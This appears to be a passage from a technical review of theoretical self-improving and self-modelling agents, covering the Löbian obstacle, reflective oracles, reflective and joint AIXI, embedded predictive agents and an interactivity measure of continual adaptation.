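Step 4 is a problem if both agents use the same proof system, because the current agent then has to prove that its own system proves only truths. This would imply that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system with ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Adding step 4 as an axiom makes things worse. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" already proves the statement itself. The agent could then prove that every action, including the most harmful one, is at least as good as the fallback.

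Without the axiom, the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe successor, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. An agent with too much trust runs into what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose it wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. The next version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory does press it, because the weakness that stops it from approving safe successors also stops it from completing this argument.

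One partial solution uses a ladder of proof systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can hand over to a successor on the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom. Fallenstein has also constructed an infinite sequence in which each system proves that the next one is right about a limited kind of statement. These are claims that something holds at every time, where a program can check each time separately, such as the claim that for every t, "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If utilities are discounted and computable, the comparisons the agent needs have this form, so it can justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

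They argue that the Gödel machine has the same difficulty and a stranger one. It must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing as it is. If its proof system were inconsistent, its current program might accept any rewrite, and by luck that could be the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that another option is strictly better. This conflicts with Schmidhuber's expectation that the benefits of small rewrites would be easy to prove.

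In this model, improvement means higher expected utility, but the agent has no way to recognise an improvement when the new version reasons as well as the agent does. Giving up formal proof may not avoid the problem, since Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form in a system based on probabilities.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

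The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth requires the true environment to be among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. No program computes AIXI, so when two AIXIs play each other, the condition fails for both.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses an example with two players to explain why adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. Suppose Ann has a list of strategies that Bob might use, Bob has a similar list for Ann, and each plays the best response to their beliefs about the other. Ann's best response may be missing from Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and so may his own best response, which may now be missing from Ann's list. If she adds that, her best response may change again. Ann and Bob need lists that already contain the best responses those lists lead to.

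Such lists become possible with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that closes a similar gap for Self-AIXI. The oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that every reflective oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2. The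 program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the rule allows a random answer.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose their values are 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference, here 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal. The agent is a program with access to the oracle. If its hypotheses are also programs with access to the oracle, they include worlds that contain agents of the same kind. This version is called reflective AIXI.

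*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate its answers. It also proves that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because the random answers remove too much information. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because an ordinary program with a source of random numbers can approximate it. Nobody has shown that such a program can approximate exact AIXI, where ties between actions cause trouble.

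They leave open how to treat recursive self-improvement in this version, because its computation is unlimited. Wyeth adds that such an agent would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. He tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that there was little interesting to say about it.

### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Joint AIXI puts the agent's actions inside its model of the world more directly. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. To evaluate an action, it takes the probability of each percept given the history and that action, then plans as AIXI does.

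AIXI updates the weight of each hypothesis based only on how well it predicts percepts. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also loses weight if it predicted the agent's actions badly, even if it predicted every percept correctly.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this can prevent the agent from learning a very simple environment, in which the only percept is a reward equal to the latest action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1. AIXI's own mixture avoids this failure because it includes a short program that copies the action, and this program keeps its full weight whatever the agent does.

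No program can generate the troublesome sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They consider the worst case because it is hard to guarantee anything about joint AIXI's actions, which, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its hypotheses.

The repair is to normalise Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol, which add up to less than 1. Suppose the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, with 0.6 missing. Normalising divides both numbers by their total of 0.4, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. It follows that in the copying environment, the original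 predictor keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong reward.

They doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also describe another mixture, which extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and then updates only on percepts. It assigns every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns, so it can learn to predict the copying environment too.

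Joint AIXI has unlimited computation and always follows the best plan according to its beliefs. Only those beliefs change, so it gives no new account of improvement.

### Predicting oneself among others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has the agent predict its own actions together with its percepts, and solves the grain-of-truth problem that joint AIXI leaves open. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes both the agent and its environment. After each action, the agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in.

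Its own action can therefore be evidence about other agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against what may be an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects an unrelated opponent that cooperates half the time. Its expected rewards are:

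Cooperate: 2p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + p

Defect: 1 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 − p

It cooperates if p is greater than 1/2. This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action. In causal decision theory, the agent counts only what the action causes. One player's choice does not affect the other's, so an agent following causal decision theory defects whatever p is. Which theory is right remains disputed. The paper favors evidential decision theory partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models also predict what follows an action without separating causes from correlations.

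A universal prior gives more weight to universes in which other agents are similar to the agent itself. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the opponent's is an unrelated program of the same length, describing a universe that contains both takes about 2,000 bits. If the opponent is a copy, the description might take only 1,020 bits, which would give that universe about 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much prior weight. The paper proves that the prior links agents and environments in this way for every universal machine, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

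To consider universes that contain agents like itself, the agent can use either a reflective oracle or a new device called the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's hypotheses are programs that can consult the inductor's own predictions. The inductor ignores the probability that a program never produces another symbol, whereas a reflective oracle can assign that probability to either answer. However, agents that use the inductor must all share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

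This framework describes a kind of improvement. An agent that plans k steps ahead estimates what happens after that by predicting its own behaviour. These predictions may be poor at first. Once the agent has learned to predict that it will plan k steps ahead, planning another k steps has the effect of looking 2k steps ahead, and so on. The proof that such agents approach unlimited planning needs an assumption like the one behind Self-AIXI, and the paper shows that this assumption fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. An agent that gradually increases k doesn't need the assumption. In both cases the planning procedure is part of the agent's definition, and the agent does not rewrite it.

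Genewein and colleagues present this framework as an answer to two shortcomings of AIXI: it cannot regard itself as part of its environment, and it cannot model other AIXIs. The framework does address both in the hypotheses the agent can consider, but it does not turn AIXI into an agent with limited time and memory. Genewein and colleagues also say that a significant gap remains between the theory and current AI.

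### When the environment interferes with actions

Self-prediction can also help an agent cope with damage. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 1 if it enters such a room and works properly, but malfunctions 30% of the time and loses 5. AIXI assumes that it will act as planned, so it expects to earn 1 and goes back in every time. A robot that predicts its own behaviour can learn to expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so it stays out.

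Wyeth's version, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together and optimises only its current action. As a result, it may reject a good action because it doesn't trust itself to follow through. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices would be nearly optimal, but he later found a gap in the proof and no longer thinks the theorem is true as stated.

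### Improvement with limited capacity

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, also study agents that the environment runs, but add structure that Orseau and Ring leave out. Their environment can simulate any program, and the same local rule applies everywhere, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region with an input, an output and an internal state. The agent's capacity can't exceed the size of that region, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

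They propose a measure called interactivity, which needs no outside reward. It is the length of the shortest program for the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour when given the agent's past. Some rough figures for the next 1,000 bits show how it works:

| Future behaviour | Shortest program | Shortest program given the past | Interactivity |
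|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| New coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A replay of 1,000 earlier coin flips | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity, and they propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. They call the proposal a thesis because it is speculative. The last row of the table may be a reason to doubt it, since a machine that only replays a recording does not adapt.

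No agent can calculate its own interactivity exactly, so another version of the measure uses prediction errors. It compares the agent's predictor with a frozen copy. If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 50 over some period and the updated predictor's to 20, the score is 30. If the predictor stops learning, the two are identical and the score is 0. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is never optimal, whatever its capacity.

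Lewandowski and colleagues tested the second version on agents that observed only their own actions. Agents with deep nonlinear networks could not keep their scores up, and their actions showed no predictable pattern. Agents with deep linear networks learned to produce slowly changing waves, which a predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Adding layers raised their scores considerably, while widening layers helped only a little. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that sustains a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward. The experiment had no external task, so it could not test this.
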